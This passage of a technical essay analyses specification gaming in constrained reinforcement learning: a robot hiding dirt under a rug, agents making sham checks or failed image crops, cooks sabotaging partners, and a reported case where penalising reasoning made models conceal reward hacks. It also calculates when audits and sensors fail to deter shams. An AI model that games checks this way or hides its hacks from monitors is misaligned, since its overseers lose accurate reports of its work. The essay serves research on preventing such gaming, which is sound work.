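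The first experiments used penalties with fixed weights and tested seven weights for each behavior. With two behaviors, 2 of 49 training runs produced a character that met the requirements and performed well. With three behaviors, none of 343 did.

Their alternative uses indicator costs, which are 1 if a behavior occurs on a step and 0 otherwise. The average of such a cost is the share of steps with that behavior, so the designer can choose the limit directly:

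```
(1/N) Σ Cₖ(sᵢ, aᵢ) ≤ dₖ
```

Here N is the number of steps in a sample and dₖ is the limit for behavior k. The requirement to face the marker becomes a 10% limit on not facing it. The minimum requirement then has the same form as the caps in Safety Gym, but standing still doesn't automatically satisfy it, because the character has to turn toward the marker.

An ordinary multiplier keeps growing while an agent fails to meet its constraint, which can destabilize training. Roy and colleagues therefore make all the weights add up to 1:

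```
λₖ = exp(zₖ) / [ exp(a₀) + Σ exp(zⱼ) ]
λ₀ = 1 − Σ λₖ
```

The algorithm adjusts the values z during training, a₀ is a constant, and λ₀ is the weight on the task reward. The weight of a constraint relative to the task reward is now λₖ/λ₀. In one test, the constraint was never to touch the ground, which was at first impossible. Ordinary multipliers grew until performance collapsed, while the normalized version remained stable and recovered once the constraint became feasible.

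When there are many constraints, normalization can leave the task reward with too little weight. If a₀ and all five z values are 0, the task reward has a weight of one-sixth. If the agent struggles to meet the constraints and all five z values rise to 3, that weight falls to about 1%, which gives the agent little incentive to do the task.

In the experiments, the character learned to reach the goal while meeting any one of the five constraints, but when given all five, it met them and failed entirely at the task. Roy and colleagues call this a trivial behavior. For example, a character could meet all five constraints by standing on safe ground, facing the marker and recharging when necessary.

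They then added a success constraint, which requires the character to reach its goal in 99% of episodes. The constraint's multiplier rises while the character fails, and eventually the character met all the requirements and reached the goal. Training was faster when the weight on the task reward was the larger of λ₀ and this multiplier, because the character then also received the small rewards for getting closer to the goal, instead of having to reach it by chance first. The method also worked with four behavior constraints in a much larger world with buildings and uneven ground, where the required success rate was 80%.

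### What the success constraint rules out

The success constraint excludes policies that meet the behavior rates by abandoning the task, but it doesn't require the behaviors to serve their purposes. Suppose a shortcut to the goal takes 60 steps, 3 of them (5%) in lava. If the character first waits on safe ground for 240 steps while facing the marker, it spends 1% of its time in lava and still reaches the goal. Discounting discourages the delay, but neither the lava limit nor the success constraint forbids it.

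The character could also get credit for facing the marker without doing anything useful. The marker counts as visible if it lies within a fixed angle in front of the character. The description mentions no test for obstacles, so a character in the larger world might get credit for facing the marker through a wall. The character can also turn independently of its direction of travel, so it could walk backward to the goal while facing the marker. Whether this matters depends on why the designer wants the behavior, since a player might find the character either attentive or odd.

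Roy and colleagues evaluated their characters by task reward and by how often each behavior occurred. Frequency comes close to measuring the purpose of the lava constraint, but for facing the marker it is only a count. They also published videos from which viewers can judge the behavior, but their reported results include no such judgment. Their experiments therefore show that an agent can meet several minimum rates and complete a task, but not that it meets those rates as a designer would want.

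### A cleaning robot that hides dirt

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* measures the intended result separately from what a sensor detects. In its environment, CleaningGridWorld, a robot has 40 steps to clean four dirty squares on a five-by-five grid. It can carry dirt to a bin one unit at a time or cover the dirt with a rug.

The proxy reward comes from a sensor that counts squares without visible dirt, so it rises when the robot covers dirt or picks it up. The true reward counts only deliveries to the bin. The proposed fix adds a cost of 1 each time the robot covers dirt and another if it is still carrying dirt at the end. The table shows how much each unit of dirt adds to the three totals.

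| What happens to the dirt | Gain in proxy reward | True reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot delivers it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The robot covers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot picks it up but never delivers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot leaves it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the proxy gain equals the true reward plus the cost, so the totals for an episode obey the same identity:

```
proxy = true + cost
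```

A hard limit K on the cost would keep the true reward at or above the proxy gain minus K in every episode. The experiment instead used a fixed penalty of 2 per unit of cost. Ignoring discounting and a small extra reward for moving in the right direction, the robot maximizes proxy − 2 × cost, which equals true − cost.

The robot trained without the penalty covered two squares and delivered no dirt, while the one trained with it covered none and delivered two of the four units of dirt. A hand-written honest policy delivered an average of 3.6 units over 20 random layouts, so the trained robot still had room to improve.

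The paper concludes that covering and abandoning dirt had both disappeared, but its figures contradict this. The penalized robot had a proxy gain of 3, a true reward of 2 and a cost of 1. Since it covered nothing, it must have been carrying one undelivered unit at the end. One possible reason is that the penalty for undelivered dirt comes only at the last step. With a discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 2 that is 35 steps away is worth only about 0.33, less than the immediate gain of 1 for picking up the dirt. The robot's input also doesn't include the time remaining.

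It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the penalty. The penalized robot trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. The demonstrations were apparently necessary, because in an earlier version new experience gradually overwrote them and performance fell back toward that of the robot without the penalty. Training a robot with demonstrations but no penalty would show what the penalty added.

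Both robots were trained and tested on a single layout, so the fix might not work on another. A more basic limit is that the designer knew both exploits in advance. If the robot could also block the sensor, each hidden square would raise the proxy by 1 without adding to the true reward or the cost, and the identity would fail. When the identity does hold, anyone who can measure the proxy and this cost can calculate the true reward by subtraction. The method therefore helps little where true success is hard to measure, which is where designers most need a proxy.

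### What a benchmark for minimum requirements would record

CleaningGridWorld could test minimum requirements with a small change. The robot would earn its reward from another task, and a constraint would require the sensor to register at least three squares as cleaned. The benchmark would count deliveries separately and keep that count out of training. The existing results show why it would need both the sensor count and the delivery count. The grid starts with 20 squares that count as clean, so the proxy gain is the final sensor count minus 20.

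| Policy | Squares the sensor registers as cleaned | Units delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written policy that covers dirt | 4.0 | 0 |
| Hand-written honest policy | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Robot trained with the penalty | 3 | 2 |

All three policies would meet the requirement, and the one that covers dirt would have the highest measured credit. Deliveries make up 0%, 92% and 67% of their measured credit.

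The benchmark would also need the task reward of a reference policy designed to fulfill the requirement as intended, and of at least one policy known to satisfy it only nominally. If an agent gives up much less reward than the reference policy, there is reason to inspect its behavior. If even the reference policy can't meet the requirement, an agent's failure to meet it is little evidence about the training method. An agent can bunch its visits together, or skip them in most episodes, and still have an acceptable average, so the benchmark should record when the required behavior occurred in each episode and, for conditional rules, how often the rule's trigger occurred.

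Testing should cover several levels of strictness for the requirement and continue after the agent first meets it, since the agent may later find a way to fake compliance. The benchmark should also contain exploits that the constraint's designers don't know about, because designers with a new requirement usually have to guard against exploits that nobody has found yet. CleaningGridWorld, by contrast, tests whether a penalty can suppress two known exploits.

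## Writing requirements whose cheapest fulfillment is the intended one

A requirement works as intended only if the intended behavior loses less reward per unit of credit than any other behavior that earns credit. The table compares the main cases in which another behavior lost less, with one repair for each.

| Requirement | What counted | Cheap substitute | How it came to light | Repair and result |
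|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use image operations in at least 30% of responses | Any operation, even a failed one | A failed or off-target crop | A judge model inspected the crops | Reward for evidence in the crop: about 80% of correct answers had a relevant crop, against 43% and 57% for two earlier models |
| Base answers on search results | Well-formed calls and a correct answer | A search whose results the agent ignores | Researchers replaced the results with a meaningless word | Reward for reacting to altered evidence: accuracy was 4 to 11 points higher |
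| Football policies with different strategies | Differences between actions | Random commands from an idle player | Researchers counted passing routes | Distance between states: 3.0 corner-kick routes instead of 1.7 |
| Cooking policies with different conventions | Low reward when paired with each other | Sabotage of unfamiliar partners | Researchers inspected the games | Only best responses allowed: the policies cooperated perfectly |
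| Varied answers to a math problem | Distance between text embeddings | Random text after the correct answer | Researchers read the responses | Score for the whole response: the padding disappeared |
| Randomness in a language model | Average entropy over all tokens | Meaningless tokens | Researchers tracked which tokens became uncertain | Entropy counted only over likely tokens: accuracy was 1.6 points above a plain bonus |
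| 20% of time at a loading dock | Average share of time | One long stay, or visits in only a fifth of runs | Calculation | Share measured within a short window: in a similar maintenance task, a policy with a counter met the target in every window |
| Reset after crossing an activation square | Whether the run obeyed the rule | A path that avoids the square | A counterfactual test of each path | Rewards for progress: less avoidance than in comparable policies |
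| A clean floor | Squares without visible dirt | Dirt under a rug | A separate count of deliveries | Penalty for hiding dirt, plus demonstrations: no covering, and two of four units delivered |

### Three kinds of substitute

Many of these substitutes are empty actions, which earn full credit without serving the requirement's purpose. Examples are failed crops, ignored searches, text after a finished answer, dirt under a rug and the sham check. In the linear program, the credit c(s,a) is wrong for at least one state-action pair, so the designer has to change the measurement.

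Other substitutes are real behavior that occurs where it doesn't matter. The idle footballer's commands do differ between policies, and a robot that stays at the dock for 200 consecutive steps is there the whole time. The sabotaging cook does fail with other partners, but only in games that don't affect its own self-play reward. In such cases, the credit for each step may be accurate. The mistake is to add up credit from states, runs or times that can't replace one another, and a better sensor wouldn't correct it.

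Avoidance is possible when a duty applies only in certain situations. Let T be the set of states in which it applies, such as those with a warning light on. A rule that the agent respond in at least a share b of them reads:

```
Σ ρ(s,a) c(s,a)  ≥  b · Σ ρ(s,a)        both sums over states s in T
```

An agent that never enters T satisfies this rule because both sides are zero. Neither more accurate credit assignment nor a separate requirement for each state changes this, so the designer has to address the trigger itself.

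### Observed behavior and calculated loopholes

Researchers observed some of these substitutes in trained agents. Su and colleagues saw failed image operations accumulate during training, Chen and colleagues found padding after correct answers, and two groups found agents sabotaging their partners. The browser arithmetic that Williams and colleagues studied appeared in a widely used product.

Most of these systems had a bonus or a faulty reward rather than a constraint with an adjustable multiplier. The cleaning robot's sensor count, for example, was its reward. A bonus keeps rewarding the agent after it has done enough, so these cases may overstate how often a true minimum would lead to the same behavior. The football experiments come closer to a true minimum because their algorithm adjusted its multipliers. It still produced policies that shared one corner-kick route when the players' actions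 counted toward the measured difference between policies.

Other loopholes have been shown only by calculation. Nobody has reported a trained robot that meets a dock quota in one long block, a research agent that runs pointless searches and truthfully marks them unhelpful, or a game character that faces its marker through a wall. The calculations show that such behavior would satisfy the requirement, but they don't show that a learning algorithm would find it. Checking for it often takes little effort, though. For example, a log of visit times would reveal the long block.

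### Making the real check cheaper than the sham

In the sham-check example, a task step earns a reward of 1, a sham check 0.9 and a real check 0, and the sensor must register checks on 20% of steps. Suppose a better sensor gives a sham check only a fraction q of the credit it gives a real one. Compared with a task step, a sham check then loses 0.1/q of reward per unit of credit, while a real check loses 1. Real checks therefore meet the requirement with less lost reward only if q is below 0.1.

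| Credit for a sham | Sham checks at the optimum | Real checks at the optimum | Reward | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 0% | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 0% | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 0.15 | 94% | 6% | 0.85 | 1.06 |
| 0.05 | 0% | 20% | 0.80 | 1.00 |

A sensor that rejects three-quarters of shams is worse than one that accepts them all, because the agent performs four times as many shams to make up the lost credit. Improving the sensor further would have succeeded, but a designer who stopped there might conclude that better sensors don't work. The threshold for q also depends on how much reward the agent loses by shamming. If it lost only 0.01, q would have to be below 0.01.

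Gating can lower q without a new sensor. Suppose an inspection counts only if the agent then reports the correct gauge reading. An agent that skips the inspection can still guess, so q is the chance that its guess is right. With 20 equally likely readings, q is 0.05 and inspecting is the better choice. But if the report is either "fault" or "no fault" and 1% of machines have a fault, an agent that always reports "no fault" is right 99% of the time. Planting faults in half of the machines would lower q only to 0.5, which is still too high. Rewarding crops and searches only when the answer is correct has the same weakness on questions that a model can answer without the tool.

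An audit leaves the sensor alone and inspects a random sample of the registered checks. If it catches a sham with probability p and subtracts a penalty F, the sham earns 0.9 − pF on average. Both kinds of check earn the same credit, so the real check wins if:

```
p · F > 0.9
```

Auditing 5% of checks therefore deters shams only if the penalty exceeds 18, the reward for 18 task steps, even if the auditor recognizes every sham it sees. With a penalty of 16, a sham still yields 0.1 more reward than a real check, so the optimal policy makes as many shams as before. Also canceling the credit for caught shams lowers the threshold only from 18 to 17. If the auditor recognizes 90% of shams but wrongly flags 10% of real checks, the threshold rises to 22.5, and each real check then loses about 0.11 on average in undeserved penalties.

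Large, rare penalties work especially badly with GRPO, because it rescales rewards within each group of responses. Suppose each of eight responses contains one check, four of the checks are shams, and the auditor examines 5% of checks. In 81% of such groups the auditor catches nothing, so the responses with shams score one standard deviation above the group's average and those with real checks score one below. If the auditor catches one sham, that response scores about 2.6 standard deviations below average however large the penalty is, and the other three with shams still score above average. On balance, training favors shams at any penalty unless the auditor catches at least about a quarter of them. Subtracting the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation, as in the formula that Hou and colleagues give for CodeV, restores the threshold of 18.

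### Requirements for each state, run or time window

These repairs would not stop an agent from making real checks where they are useless. Suppose half of all steps fall in quiet hours, when task steps earn nothing, and faults develop only in busy hours. The agent can meet a 20% average without losing any reward by checking on 40% of quiet steps and never during busy hours. A separate 20% requirement for busy hours prevents this and lowers the average reward by 0.1 per step. But the designer has to know which hours matter, and each additional requirement needs its own measurement and multiplier.

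Requiring the quota in every run excludes the split policy but may make the problem infeasible, as on the frozen islands.

Requiring a check within each time window limits the delay between checks, but the policy needs memory. A policy that counts steps can make one real check in every five-step window by checking on 20% of steps. A policy without memory that checks at random on 20% of steps leaves about 33% of those windows without a check. To cover 95% of them, it would have to check on 45% of steps, which would reduce its reward from 0.80 to 0.55. The designer should therefore include the time since the last check in the agent's input.

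The window should also slide forward one step at a time. If the designer divides time into fixed blocks of five steps, the agent can check on the first step of one block and the last step of the next, with eight unchecked steps in between. Even with a sliding window, the agent can still check at the least useful moment within it.

### Measuring effects instead of actions

A designer can also give credit only for what an action achieves, so that a crop without the object or an idle player's commands earn nothing. On problems with checkable solutions, Li and colleagues' meaning-based diversity reward raised the success rate both for single attempts and over several attempts.

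The next loophole is to produce the effect trivially. A crop of nearly the whole image contains almost any object the question might mention. Hou and colleagues anticipated this and told their judge to reject crops in which the object is small or barely visible. They also began with worked examples with few oversized crops. They mention comparing each crop with a marked box around the object as an alternative, but someone would have to mark the boxes, and some tasks have none.

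The choice of judge also affects the result. CodeV averaged 54.2% on reasoning benchmarks with a 32-billion-parameter judge, 52.4% with GPT-5 Nano, and 51.2% with a reward for accuracy alone. On perception benchmarks, the figures were 69.7%, 68.7% and 67.5%.

Combining several measures makes each one harder to exploit, but it adds settings to tune. If tool use becomes erratic, Zhou advises tightening the coherence requirement before raising the penalties. If the model stops exploring, Zhou advises loosening the requirement slightly.

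The record of an effect should also come from outside the agent. The CodeV audit included Thyme, another 7-billion-parameter vision model, which called its tools in fewer than 10% of responses. It often reasoned as though it had cropped the image when it had not. Counting mentions of cropping in its reasoning would therefore include crops that never happened, an error that a log of executed code would avoid.

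Penalizing what a model writes has a similar problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. According to the result quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

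### Altering the evidence

The result of altering a tool's output depends on which part of the response the designer compares. The table shows how often three models changed their reasoning, later tool calls or answers when Hou and colleagues altered the crops in four ways.

| Model | Reasoning changed | Later tool calls changed | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeV | 79% to 90% | 24% to 51% | 8% to 10% |
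| Pixel Reasoner | 17% to 40% | 3% to 18% | 1% to 4% |
| DeepEyes | 3% to 6% | 0% to 0.5% | 5% to 6% |

A reward for changes in reasoning would therefore give CodeV far more credit than a reward for changes in its answers. A model could also exploit it by commenting on the altered crop and then answering as it would have anyway. Comparing answers avoids this but takes more computation than the Proof-of-Use test, which compares only verdicts.

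Such a test can also reward an agent for depending on false information. Ma and colleagues reward the agent for finding an invented passage helpful even if it is false, so training might make the agent more willing to trust fabricated sources. A better test would mix true and false passages and reward the agent for telling them apart, though someone would have to establish which are true.

### Giving credit only where the action is needed

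A relevant crop or search may still be unnecessary. A designer can compare responses with and without the tool, which takes a lot of compute, or have a judge identify unnecessary calls. The judge takes less compute, but it relies on an estimate of what a competent model can answer alone, which may differ from what the model in training can answer.

Credit based on the difference between two conditions also gives the agent a reason to do badly in one of them. A cook trained to have low cross-play reward sabotages unfamiliar partners, and a model paid for the benefit of its tool could give wrong answers on purpose when it doesn't use the tool. Suppose half of the responses use the tool, with accuracy A, and the other half don't, with accuracy B. Every correct answer earns 1, and each response with the tool also earns w times the measured benefit:

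```
average reward = (A + B)/2 + w · (A − B)/2
```

Lowering B by 0.1 changes the average reward by 0.05 · (w − 1), so deliberate failure raises the reward only if w is above 1. A designer can remove the incentive by measuring B with a fixed copy of the model from before training. But that baseline becomes outdated as the model improves, and the tool then gets credit for questions the model has learned to answer without it.

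### Learning constraints from demonstrations

Demonstrating the intended behavior may be easier than defining it. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, assume the designer has a simple reward for the task and some examples from an expert who also obeys unstated rules. Their algorithm infers what the expert avoids.

A neural network assigns each pair of state and action a score ζ between 0 and 1, where 1 means allowed. The algorithm trains an agent to maximize reward while almost never using forbidden pairs. It then adjusts the network in this direction:

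```
average gradient of log ζ over expert runs  −  average gradient of log ζ over agent runs
```

This raises the scores of what the expert does and lowers the scores of what only the agent does. The algorithm alternates between the two steps until the agent's behavior resembles the expert's. An extra term favors forbidding as little as possible.

In one experiment on reward hacking, an agent is supposed to drive clockwise around a rectangular track and gets a reward of 3 each time it drives onto a tile marked with a dollar sign. An agent trained on this reward alone stepped back and forth on one tile and earned more than the expert, who went around the track. With the learned constraints, the agent matched the expert's performance. A simple classifier trained to separate the two kinds of run did much worse.

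A baseline adapted from imitation learning did as well as their method on the track, but worse when the researchers transferred constraints from a simulated four-legged robot to a simpler robot and to a version of the original with two disabled legs. Only their method's constraints allowed expert-level reward. With constraints from the baseline or the classifier, the new robots broke no rules but earned less than robots trained without constraints, which suggests that these constraints ruled out too much.

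In the sham-check example, the algorithm could compare an expert's real checks with an agent's sham checks and learn to forbid the shams. With the 20% requirement still in place, a real check would be the easiest remaining way to meet it. If the agent then discovered another sham, the algorithm could learn to forbid that too in the next comparison, so the designer wouldn't have to know every exploit in advance. Anwar and colleagues did not test minimum requirements, so this is only a possible use of their method.

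The network can forbid only what its input lets it distinguish. If its input is only the sensor's count, it can't tell real checks from sham ones. It also learns which actions to forbid, not how many are required, so it could learn a rule such as "check every fifth step" only if the input included the time since the last check. It could then forbid everything else when a check was due. The derivation assumes that actions have predictable results.

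The demonstrations must also be sound. When Su and colleagues asked GPT-4o for examples of reasoning with image operations, some included an operation that went wrong but still reached the correct answer through text alone. The researchers therefore used a template to build each example around a known visual detail. Nothing in the original examples would have led an algorithm that learns constraints from them to forbid useless operations.

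### The multiplier as a warning sign

If a requirement should noticeably reduce the agent's reward but its multiplier is near zero, the way the agent meets it deserves inspection. In the sham-check example, the designer expects a multiplier of 1 and finds 0.1. The designer can notice this gap without knowing the exploit, using only an estimate of the multiplier under honest compliance, for example from a hand-written policy that makes real checks.

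Training with a bonus or a pass-or-fail grader produces no multiplier to inspect. The designer can instead enforce the requirement at two levels and compare the rewards. In the example, the reward lost per unit of tightening is 0.1 for the sham policy and 1 for an honest one. The comparison takes a second training run, and random variation between runs could hide a small difference.

A low multiplier can also have causes other than degenerate fulfillment. The intended behavior may sacrifice no reward, as with the equally short routes through the grid. The agent may have learned to benefit from the required behavior and exceed the minimum without pressure from the constraint, which makes the multiplier zero. Pixel Reasoner, for example, ended up far above its minimum, though many of its correct answers still lacked a relevant crop. The designer may also have overestimated how much reward the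 requirement would sacrifice, or the algorithm may not have finished adjusting the multiplier.

A high multiplier does not prove honest compliance either. When the sensor gives shams 0.15 of the credit, the multiplier is above 1 even though most checks are shams. With a 5% audit and a penalty of 16, the multiplier is 0.9 and every check is a sham. Both repairs raise the multiplier before they make shams a worse option than real checks, so a low multiplier is most useful as a warning before the designer has tried to fix anything.

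The experiments in the table did not test this idea. Su and colleagues set their multipliers in advance, so the values could not show how easily the model met the requirement. The football researchers adjusted theirs, but judged the policies by passing routes and win rates. A direct test would train agents with several sensors, some of which count sham checks as real, and record the multiplier and a separate count of real checks. It should include tasks in which real checks are easy, to measure how often a low multiplier raises a false alarm.
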